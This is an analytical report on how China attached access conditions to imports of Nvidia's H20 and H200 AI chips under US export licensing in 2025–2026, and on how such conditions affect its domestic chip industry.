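# How importing states use access conditions to build domestic AI chip industries

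## Export licences, import approvals and the conditions attached to them

AI chips are processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Since July 2025 it has allowed some of these sales again, first of the H20, a chip with reduced computing power that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and then of the much more powerful H200. In a partial relaxation of export controls like this one, the exporting government allows sales of some controlled products, under limits, but not of its best ones.

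The Chinese government refused some purchases of American chips and attached terms to others, reportedly including a requirement to buy Chinese chips as well. These terms are access conditions, which an importing government demands in return for its approval. Governments have attached them to many imported technologies, from computers to airliners, usually in the hope of building a domestic industry that can later replace the imports. The US government hopes the sales will instead help American industry. When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, reopened H200 sales in January 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

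### The two gates

A foreign buyer can install a controlled chip only if both the exporting and importing governments allow the sale. The exporting government decides whether to grant an export licence, which is permission to sell the product to a named buyer or country. The importing government decides whether to give import approval, either by written rule or by private instruction.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take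 factory capacity away from American customers, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of each shipment.

Routing the chips through a laboratory on American soil also lets Washington collect a 25 per cent tariff, as Tang and Tran (2026) explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Their memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites an estimate that the rule would let Chinese customers buy just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories looked likely to make in 2026.

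Much of China's control over AI chip imports is unwritten. Officials steer purchases through window guidance, unpublished instructions that firms treat as rules, so outsiders learn about it mostly from journalists with sources inside the companies. By autumn 2026, those journalists were reporting that China was letting in only small numbers of chips. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), American officials had received requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and had approved more than 879,000. But *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received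 about 10,000 each.

The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be $4,000 a chip for 600,000 chips. The Reuters story implies a Chinese street price of well over $30,000 a chip a year earlier, server included, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 80,000 chips. Either most of the stockpile had not yet been counted as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high. In both cases, Washington had licensed far more chips than Beijing had let in.

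The exporting state can also restrict chips that firms in the importing state want, as the American government did in April 2025 when it restricted the H20 by a letter to Nvidia while Chinese firms were keen to buy it. The seller can also stop supplying. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the H200 family to China and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

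Some Chinese firms get computing power without export licences or import approvals. Some have bought chips through intermediaries. By late October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Firms can also rent time on chips in data centres abroad without importing anything. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets these rentals by requiring licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centres are (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

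### The parts of a domestic chip ecosystem

A domestic chip ecosystem is the group of local firms that produce and use AI chips. Designers draw the circuits with specialised software. China's leading designer is Huawei, which designs the Ascend series. A factory then prints the circuits on silicon. SMIC, China's main manufacturer of advanced chips, relies on foreign machines that companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan service, while Naura and AMEC are building Chinese alternatives. The resulting piece of silicon, called a die, needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Packaging joins the die and the memory into one unit.

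A finished chip is of little use without programming software. Nvidia's is CUDA, for which developers first wrote most AI code, and Huawei's newer equivalent is CANN. Chipmakers also need customers, which in China include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Besides paying for the chips, these companies find faults and write code that makes the chips easier for later buyers to use.

American controls apply at several of these points. The licensing rule for the H200 concerns finished chips. Rhodium Group's July 2025 research note, *Back to the Future*, examines the controls at the other points and finds gaps in most of them. Washington was slow to restrict HBM, which gave Chinese firms time to build stockpiles. It restricted chipmaking tools, but foreign suppliers continued to service machines that SMIC already had. It tried to keep Huawei out of foreign factories, but Huawei obtained dies from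 TSMC through two little-known Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir. It imposed controls on design software in 2025 and lifted them within weeks as part of a trade negotiation. The November 2026 rule tightens the restrictions on foreign factories again by narrowing the ways they and packaging firms can show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

A partial relaxation like the one for the H200 therefore gives customers another chip to buy but leaves the restrictions on tools, memory and foreign factories in place. Rhodium Group expected this combination, reasoning that a government which wants Nvidia to outsell Huawei has no interest in helping Huawei to manufacture. The effect on the importer's industry depends largely on which part of the chain is holding it back. Imported H200s take few sales from Chinese factories if those factories can already sell every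 AI chip they make, but may take many if they have chips left over.

### Types of access condition

An importing government can set terms at several points, and a single approval can carry more than one term. The examples below come from China's handling of the H200 where possible, but the last two are illustrations.

- A purchase ratio ties each quantity of foreign chips to a set quantity of domestic ones. Tang and Tran describe reports of a "70:30" ratio on some Chinese approvals.
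- A quantity cap limits how many foreign chips a firm, or the whole country, may buy. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), firms had to state how many chips they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000.
- An approved-buyer list names the firms that may import. ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s by August, as Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, reported.
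- A limit on use fixes what the chips may do, or where. Chinese officials reportedly offered H200s for training AI models and wanted firms to favour Chinese chips for inference, the work of running a finished model. Most of each company's American-licensed allowance also had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
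- A security review makes entry depend on an official examination of the product. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, can use cybersecurity and data rules to keep foreign technology out of critical systems, Rhodium Group notes.
- A local content requirement sets a minimum share of domestic parts or equipment. A government might insist, for example, that any data centre it subsidises fill half its racks with domestic chips.
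- A licensing or joint production term obliges the foreign company to share its design or to manufacture with a local partner. A foreign designer might have to license one generation of a chip to a local factory in order to sell the next.

These terms help different parts of the domestic industry. A limit on what imported chips can be used for gives domestic designers customers for the restricted work, along with the software experience that comes from doing it. In this case the limit left training, the harder job, to Nvidia. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary training bottleneck without giving up on self-sufficiency. Local content rules can directly support toolmakers, which rules about finished chips affect only indirectly. Licensing passes on knowledge, but it is hard to obtain from a seller whose own government forbids the transfer.

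A purchase ratio requires firms to buy at least *k* domestic chips for every foreign one, so a firm that imports *F* foreign chips must buy at least *kF* domestic ones. Larger imports therefore bring larger domestic orders. Under a quantity cap, the domestic industry gets only whatever demand the permitted imports leave unmet, and buyers may rent computing power abroad instead. A ratio also acts as a cap when domestic supply is short. If domestic factories can supply only *S* chips, firms can import at most *S/k* foreign ones. With a one-to-one ratio and 300,000 domestic chips available, firms can import at most 300,000 foreign chips, even if the exporter has licensed more.

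Some conditions restrict foreign chips without mentioning them. Rhodium Group points to 2024 energy-efficiency rules from China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, that technically bar companies from installing the H20. Companies know that officials could enforce such a rule, even if they never do.

### What "speeds or slows" means

Partial relaxation gives the importer conditional access to chips, which lies between full denial and free sale. Under full denial, the exporter licenses nothing. Under free sale, it licenses everything and the importing government attaches no conditions. Conditional access can appear to slow the importer's chip industry when compared with one of these alternatives and speed it up when compared with the other.

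Suppose, hypothetically, that Chinese firms would make 1,000,000 AI chips in a given year under full denial, 900,000 under conditional access and 500,000 under free sale. Conditional access would then lower output by 100,000 chips compared with denial and raise it by 400,000 compared with free sale. The comparison with denial matters to an official in Washington who is deciding whether to grant licences and cannot choose Beijing's conditions, while an official in Beijing who already has licensed chips on offer needs the comparison with free sale.

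In practice, neither denial nor relaxation is complete. Buyers can get around denial by smuggling chips or renting computing power, and weaker chips remain on legal sale. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards. Rhodium Group contrasts two forms of partial relaxation: a "freeze-in-place" policy, which holds the importer at a fixed level of technology, and a "sliding scale", under which the exporter permits better chips as the importer's own improve. A sliding scale gives the importer an added reason to back its domestic chips, because each advance at home pushes the exporter to offer something better.

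Four outcomes are worth measuring separately, and the simplest is the number of chips made. Even that number is uncertain. Rhodium Group found that estimates of Huawei's Ascend output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 700,000 or more, with the higher ones including dies made by TSMC. Those dies added to the count but showed little about what Chinese factories could do.

Another outcome is chip quality, usually measured by processing performance. Tang and Tran say the H200 also beats Chinese chips on power efficiency and on how well large groups of chips work together. Software adoption is the share of developers who write for CANN or another domestic system instead of CUDA. It matters because of lock-in, the cost of changing supplier once code and skills are built around one. Independence from foreign tools is the slowest outcome to change. It is the country's ability to keep making chips if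 all foreign machines and spare parts stopped arriving.

A country could increase its chip output for several years using foreign tools and stockpiled memory and be no more independent at the end. Progress in AI is also different from the health of the chip industry. Imported H200s may help a Chinese laboratory train a better model while taking sales away from Huawei, so evidence of progress in one does not establish progress in the other.

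### Three answers and the evidence for them

There are three main views on whether access to foreign chips slows an importing state's domestic industry. The first is that it does, because customers who can buy Nvidia's chips have less reason to buy local ones and help improve them. The second is that it doesn't, because the government will push for self-reliance anyway and shortages of tools and memory limit how fast the industry can produce chips. The third is that the effect depends on the importer's conditions, which determine how much demand is left for domestic suppliers.

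No single kind of evidence can show whether access conditions help build a domestic chip industry. The policy record shows what governments ordered and when, although much of it is second-hand for China. It can show that Beijing held back imports, but not whether Huawei sold more chips as a result.

Economic theory can show when a condition should help or hurt, for instance how the result changes if domestic factories are already full, but it rarely shows how large the effect is. Statistical studies can estimate the size by comparing many industries or countries with and without a given policy. However, governments tend to protect industries that already look promising, so some of the success attributed to a policy may have happened anyway. Most of the data also come from ordinary manufactured goods, whose buyers are far less tied to a supplier's software than AI chip buyers are to CUDA.

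Case histories record the sequence of events that averages leave out, including who learned what from whom and what happened when the foreign supply stopped. There are only a handful of good ones, and writers tend to pick cases whose outcomes they already know. Nobody can observe how the same industry would have developed without the policy.

Market data from China since 2022 are the most relevant evidence because they cover AI chips in the country subject to the controls at issue. But Chinese subsidies, American limits on chipmaking tools and a worldwide boom in demand for AI chips all occurred in the same few years. A rise in Huawei's sales therefore can't be attributed to the controls without an estimate of what those sales would have been under a different policy.

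## The record of China's conditions on Nvidia's H20 and H200

The US government published its terms for selling Nvidia's chips to China, and Nvidia's accounts show roughly what it sold there, but the Chinese government published almost nothing about its own conditions. Apart from a public summons to Nvidia in July 2025 and general remarks from the Chinese embassy in Washington, the evidence of China's conditions comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Some of the conditions they described were only under discussion, others were ones officials had told firms to follow, and a few visibly changed shipments to China. These differences matter most for the reported purchase ratio of 70 Nvidia chips to 30 Chinese ones, the condition that would tie domestic sales most directly to imports.

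### The H20 in 2025

The American government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April, and a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments after demand fell.

Washington reversed course that summer. Fortune (2025) reported that officials began issuing licences in July and that a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had received them, but Nvidia's filing, quoted by Capital Brief, dates the licences to August. The Trump administration announced that Nvidia and its American rival AMD would give the government 15 per cent of the proceeds. By the end of August, it had not published a regulation requiring this, and Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under the licences.

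By then Beijing had begun to object. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and press reports in August described officials discouraging firms from buying it. Licensed H20 sales had reached only about $50 million by late October, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's filing for that quarter. That is about 1 per cent of H20 revenue in the quarter when the restriction began. Beijing's discouragement probably explains most of the drop, since the licences existed and Chinese firms had been eager buyers in the spring. The lack of a regulation on the 15 per cent share may also have slowed Nvidia's shipments.

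### Washington's terms for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has roughly six times the performance of the H20. The administration put this into effect in January with a licensing rule and a tariff.

The tariff proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), sets a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States but exempts those for American data centres, researchers, start-ups and public bodies. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains that the duty therefore falls on chips not meant for use in the country. Nvidia cannot avoid it by shipping directly from the Taiwanese factories to China, because Washington still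 refuses licences for shipments from abroad by default, as the law firm Covington (2026) pointed out. The proclamation also rules out refunds of the duty when the chips leave the United States. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests that Washington chose an import duty because the American constitution restricts taxes on exports, and taxing chips in transit may get round that restriction.

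The licensing rule caps exports at half of what has been shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale, measured in total processing performance. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85 per cent of them to American customers, which gives a ceiling of 850,000 chips. Including AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X, raises the ceiling to the equivalent of close to 900,000 H200s. CNAS expected the ceiling to grow little because American customers had moved on to newer chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee put the number of approved chips at more than 879,000. If most of those were H200s or MI325Xs, Washington had licensed nearly everything the rule allowed.

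The rule also restricts who may use the chips. Exporters must certify that no military, intelligence or weapons customer will use them, even remotely, and must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A Chinese cloud company that rents out the chips needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security to share the weights of a model trained on them with anyone the licence does not cover. Weights are the numbers that make up the finished model. CNAS considered these safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Chips can change hands once inside China, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services.

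In February 2026 Nvidia was resisting the customer checks in the US licensing terms, according to Tahir's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (2026). The article relays a Reuters report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the company must comply. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia disclosed its first H200 licence later that month, for a small number of chips. Part of the delay in early 2026 therefore came from the US side, and large shipments could not have begun in January even if Beijing had welcomed them.

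### Beijing's instructions in January 2026

Beijing was holding buyers back before the American rule came out. On 7 January the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told some companies to stop ordering H200s. The officials were still deciding on import terms and did not want firms to stockpile chips. Other outlets' accounts of this report differed on whether Beijing would require purchases of domestic chips. According to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*, Beijing was "expected" to do so, while The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) wrote that officials were considering such a quota. The Chinese embassy in Washington neither confirmed nor denied the report, replying that China bases its development on its own strengths and remains open to dialogue.

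The next day Bloomberg reported that Beijing might approve imports for commercial use within the quarter, but that the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure would remain barred. But by 13 January officials had told some firms that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university laboratories, and only where the chips were "necessary". The Decoder suggested the vagueness was probably deliberate, because it let officials loosen the restriction later without withdrawing it. That month, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that H200s could not enter the country.

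Two weeks later, a Reuters story carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, cited four people who said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them. That was about as much computing power as CNAS expected China's own factories to add in the whole of 2026. But officials had not yet settled the conditions, and a fifth person said the terms were so restrictive that customers were not placing orders. A further Reuters story added DeepSeek, the Chinese AI start-up, to the approved firms, and one of its sources identified the National Development and Reform Commission as the agency setting the conditions. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was in China when the approvals reportedly came. He later told journalists in Taipei that his company had heard nothing about them and that he believed Beijing was still finalising the licence, according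 to The Standard.

The customs block is the best supported of these January measures. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in February and again in May that the company had earned nothing from the H200 in China. Her statements do not show which instruction stopped the chips, but they rule out significant licensed imports in those months.

### The evidence for the 70:30 ratio

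On 29 January, one day after the Reuters story about the three firms, the regulatory news service MLex gave a different account in *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026). It reported that the first approved companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, had clearance for several hundred thousand H200s under a "mandate" with a fixed ratio of 70 Nvidia chips to 30 domestic ones. MLex did not name its sources.

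The two accounts agree on which companies were first and roughly how many chips they could buy, but they differ on the ratio. Reuters described a tie between H200 purchases and domestic purchases as a proposal that officials had discussed, and its sources said the conditions were still open. MLex may have learned of a decision that Reuters had missed, or someone may have described a leading proposal to MLex as if it were final. Later reports do not settle the question, but they fit Reuters' account better. The accounts of Beijing's terms in July, August and November mention quantities, reasons for purchase, types of use and location, but not a ratio. In their memo, Tang and Tran refer to the 70:30 figure only as something that others had reported.

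The ratio was certainly under discussion, and one outlet reported it as imposed. No one has reported that it was enforced, and there is no public evidence that any firm had to buy Chinese chips because of it. In the months after MLex's story, there was hardly anything to enforce because the Nvidia chips were not arriving.

If the mandate was real and officials applied it to the number of chips, a 70:30 ratio would require firms to buy about 43 Chinese chips for every 100 H200s. The 400,000 H200s in the Reuters account would then bring about 171,000 domestic sales. One forecast used by CNAS put Huawei's 2026 output of the Ascend 910C at 300,000 chips, enough to satisfy the ratio for 700,000 H200s, so the ratio would have restrained imports very little. It would not have added much to Huawei's sales either if Chinese firms were already buying everything Huawei could make.

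How much extra demand a 70:30 ratio would create for Chinese chipmakers depends on how officials count it. The H200 is much more powerful than the domestic chips, so a ratio in computing power would require firms to buy more domestic chips per import than a ratio in number of chips. Officials could also increase the effect by not counting domestic chips that firms had already ordered. A ratio in money would probably be easier to meet where domestic chips were expensive for their performance.

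### Limited approvals from July

By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Washington allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which draws on a Financial Times report. Beijing was still blocking the sales. "We are uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country," Kress said that month.

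In July The Information reported that Beijing would let Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total was undecided, but even the possible ceiling of 200,000 was modest, since one data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times. A separate source confirmed the easing to the South China Morning Post, so two outlets have reported it, whereas the 70:30 ratio comes from only one.

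Feng described an additional term that required companies to explain why they needed Nvidia's chip and could not use one made in China. Unlike a purchase ratio, which gives domestic chipmakers a fixed share of orders whatever their chips can do, this requirement gives them the jobs their chips can already handle. The protected market grows as domestic chips improve, because buyers find it harder to justify choosing Nvidia. But officials have to judge each application, and a firm with skilled engineers can usually find a reason why the domestic chip will not do.

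When the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, the National Development and Reform Commission still had to approve every purchase. According to Tom's Hardware, officials directed buyers towards Hong Kong for the chips they wanted kept off the mainland, although the city does not have enough electricity to run so many.

American rules help to explain the choice of Hong Kong. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for H200 sales to Chinese companies' operations in most other countries, so a ByteDance data centre in Malaysia, for example, was not a realistic destination. But Washington counts Hong Kong as part of China for export control purposes, so it was almost the only destination left for chips that Beijing did not want on the mainland.

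At the end of August, Nvidia reported its first licensed H200 shipments to China. They made up less than 1 per cent of the quarter's $89 billion in data centre revenue (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Nvidia again left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Companies record revenue when they deliver goods, so Nvidia's accounts can be used to check the Hong Kong figure. The company's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October would cover only a fraction of 600,000 H200s at market prices.

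Earlier shipments add little. If they were worth less than 1 per cent of the previous quarter's data centre revenue, they came to at most $890 million, or about 30,000 chips at $30,000 each.

A broader measure gives a similar result. Nvidia (2026) reported $7.88 billion of revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong for the quarter that ended on 26 July. That figure covers every product, including gaming graphics cards, and would come to about $13,000 a chip even if all of it had been for the stockpile. However, Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, so the figure excludes chips that a Taiwanese server maker buys for ByteDance.

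The sales figure fits the number of chips that reportedly got through. Ten firms with 10,000 chips each, at $24,000 a chip, would account for $2.4 billion. Reuters wrote only that "several" firms had received about 10,000 each, so the match is loose, but the revenue looks like payment for chips that Beijing let in. The stockpile would then be mostly chips that Nvidia had not yet sold, which agrees with the Financial Times report in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

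The January rules make it hard to explain how 600,000 chips could have reached Hong Kong. A chip can lawfully go there only after an American laboratory has tested a sample from its shipment and someone has paid the 25 per cent duty. If the chips had a customs value of $20,000 each, the non-refundable duty would be $3 billion, more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter. Nvidia would have taken a large risk by paying that for goods Beijing was refusing to admit, though it may have done so in August, when approvals looked likely. Otherwise, some of the chips may have reached Hong Kong by other routes, or the 600,000 may include chips that were still elsewhere.

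The Hong Kong figure and the accounts can therefore both be right only if Nvidia, or a distributor that had not yet paid, still owned most of the chips. The stockpile suggests how many chips Nvidia hoped to sell. It should not count as Chinese purchases, and adding it to China's supply of computing power would overstate what Chinese firms could use by several hundred thousand chips.

### Nvidia's halt and the American rule of November 2026

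Nvidia gave up little business when it announced on 17 November that it was halting H200 shipments, which had made up about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue it reported for the quarter. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company also excluded Chinese data centre revenue from its next forecast. The halt was new, but Nvidia had excluded that revenue from earlier forecasts too, including the one for the quarter in which it then sold $2.4 billion of chips.

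Kress did not explain the halt, and its timing fits several possible reasons. Beijing was still refusing large-scale imports. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before amid allegations about his private life, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reported that the company's China business had come under closer scrutiny as a result. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). His remark suggests that politics played a part but does not show whose. The halt is therefore weak evidence about Beijing's policy, and a fall in Chinese imports after November could result from Nvidia's decision.

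The United States had announced new restrictions on rented computing power two days earlier. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The Bureau filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

According to Morrison Foerster's account of the rule, suppliers need a licence only if they know how the data centre will be used, and computing for Chinese companies counts as "significant" above a total processing performance of 12 million. That is about 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule, or somewhat more H200s. The Bureau adds linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have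 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

The new rule makes Beijing's own restrictions harder on Chinese firms. While these firms could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore, a blocked import was inconvenient and raised their costs, but it did not cut them off from the chips. If Washington enforces the rule, they will have to rely more on imports that Beijing approves, on Chinese chips or on smuggling.

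### How far each condition went

The evidence is much stronger for some conditions than for others. In the table, "discussed" means that officials were reportedly considering a condition, "imposed" means that they had reportedly told firms or customs agents to follow it, and "enforced" means that shipments or sales changed in a way consistent with it. All the reports rely on unnamed sources.

| Condition (2026) | Discussed, imposed or enforced | Main evidence |
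|---|---|---|
| Halt to new H200 orders, January | Imposed | RTÉ and The Decoder, both relaying The Information |
| Customs block, January | Imposed and enforced | The Standard; Nvidia had no H200 revenue from China by May |
| Purchases only in "special circumstances", January | Imposed, then replaced within about two weeks | The Decoder |
| No sales to the military, state bodies or critical infrastructure | Reported as part of an expected approval | The Decoder, relaying Bloomberg |
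| 70:30 purchase ratio | Discussed; imposed according to one outlet; no report of enforcement | MLex; The Standard describes a ratio only as a proposal |
| Firms must state quantity and reason, July | Imposed | The Straits Times and Feng |
| National total under 200,000, July | Discussed | The Straits Times |
| H200s for training, domestic chips preferred for inference, July | Imposed as guidance; no report of checks | AsiaOne |
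| Case-by-case approval by the state planner | Imposed and enforced | Tom's Hardware; deliveries of about 10,000 chips per firm |
| Most of each allowance to stay off the mainland, August | Imposed; the Hong Kong stockpile suggests enforcement | Tom's Hardware and AsiaOne |

The enforced conditions all apply at the border or through individual approvals, where one agency can stop a shipment. Enforcing conditions on what a firm does after the chips arrive, such as using them only for training or buying Chinese chips alongside them, would require inspectors or audits, and there are no reports of either. A firm that depends on the same officials for its next approval may comply anyway, but the public record would not show it.

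### Was Beijing bargaining or protecting its chipmakers?

Beijing may have refused the chips to gain leverage over Washington, since the Trump administration wanted the sales and collected a quarter of their value, or to keep customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. CNAS gave both explanations in January. It thought the ambiguity would strengthen Beijing's negotiating position before the meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping due in April, and would also prolong the uncertainty about foreign supply that helps producers such as Huawei grow. CNAS compared the method to China's 2021 fertiliser export controls, which relied on customs inspections instead of a published ban, so officials could adjust them in real time.

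The evidence that China used its conditions as a bargaining tool is strongest for January. Chinese officials restricted purchases to special circumstances in the same week that Washington issued its rule, and they reportedly approved 400,000 chips while Nvidia's chief executive was visiting. Because the instructions were unpublished, Beijing could withdraw them without admitting to a change of policy. Beijing also had something to bargain for, because Washington was still refusing to let Nvidia sell the more powerful B30A.

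The rest of the year fits the bargaining reading less well. Nobody has reported what Beijing wanted in exchange for admitting the chips. The refusals continued well past April, and when they eased in July, The Information's sources attributed the change to demand from Chinese laboratories that could not get enough computing power. None of the July reports mentioned an American concession. The long refusal does not disprove the bargaining reading, because a government would also keep refusing if its demands were not met. But Beijing would gain little in a negotiation by asking ByteDance to explain why a Chinese chip was not good enough.

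That requirement makes good sense as a way to protect domestic chipmakers. So does the preference for Chinese chips in inference, which they could already handle, while Nvidia kept the training jobs that they could not do well. Huawei had products that rivalled the H20 by January 2026, and Beijing discouraged purchases of that chip until licensed sales almost vanished. Huawei's products were far behind the H200, and Beijing eventually allowed some H200 imports. If Beijing had only wanted leverage, it would have had no need to treat the two chips differently. Its other measures, such as a reported requirement that new chip factories buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, also protected domestic industry and gave it nothing to trade with Washington.

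Two facts fit poorly with the view that Beijing mainly wanted to protect domestic chipmakers. First, the 400,000 chips in January would have been a generous allowance for a government that wanted to shelter Huawei, unless it came with a condition like the 70:30 ratio. Second, Chinese firms have ordered more than three million of the weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Those cards would compete with Chinese chips in inference far more directly than the H200 does. So far these are only orders, but if Beijing lets most of the cards in, protecting domestic chipmakers can't have been its main concern.

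Security is a third motive and can coexist with either of the others. It would explain why Beijing planned to bar the military, state agencies and critical infrastructure from buying H200s. It does not explain why a private firm could train models on the chip but was expected to prefer Chinese chips for running them.

Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that the White House adviser David Sacks had described China as "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy. Protecting domestic chipmakers explains the content of Beijing's terms better than bargaining with Washington does, though bargaining may have influenced their timing in January. The November restrictions should help to distinguish the two motives. Now that foreign rentals are harder to get and Nvidia is no longer shipping, Beijing would be expected to reopen the subject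 with Washington soon if it had refused the H200 mainly for leverage, but would have little reason to complain if it wanted the market for Huawei.

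## Chinese rules that reserve demand for domestic chips and tools

Much of the Chinese market would have stayed closed to the H200 even if Beijing had admitted every unit that Washington licensed. Chinese authorities have separately told publicly funded data centres to use domestic chips, favoured domestic goods in government purchasing and told chip factories to buy Chinese equipment. These measures apply regardless of what the United States licenses, and most predate President Trump's December 2025 decision to reopen H200 sales.

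### Domestic shares in data centres

The earliest target was in guidelines proposed for Shanghai in March 2024, which called for the city's AI computing centres to get more than half of their computing and storage chips from domestic suppliers by 2025. The next month, Beijing's municipal government published a plan for the city to be able to build computing centres entirely from domestically controlled technology by 2027. The plan also offered subsidies to companies that bought domestic AI chips. In August 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that Shanghai's 50 per cent share had become mandatory for data centres nationwide, but PC Gamer, which relayed the story, attributed the claim to a single adviser in the data centre industry.

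A stricter measure followed within months. Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) reported on 5 November that officials had issued guidance against using foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, including the H20, the H200 and the more powerful B200. According to TechInformed's summary of the report, new projects with any state funding may use only Chinese AI chips. Builders of projects less than 30 per cent complete must remove any installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Officials review projects that are further along case by case.

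The ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres could cover a lot of spending, since Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centre projects since 2021. Kaohoon International's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centers to Drop Foreign AI Chips* noted that the two people who described the ban did not establish whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade policies, lists the measure as in force, but it relies on the November press reports without independently confirming them.

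A later plan would reserve a minimum share for domestic suppliers instead of imposing a complete ban. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the National Development and Reform Commission was drafting a national network of AI data centres costing about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, local suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the core technology, including AI chips. The state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites.

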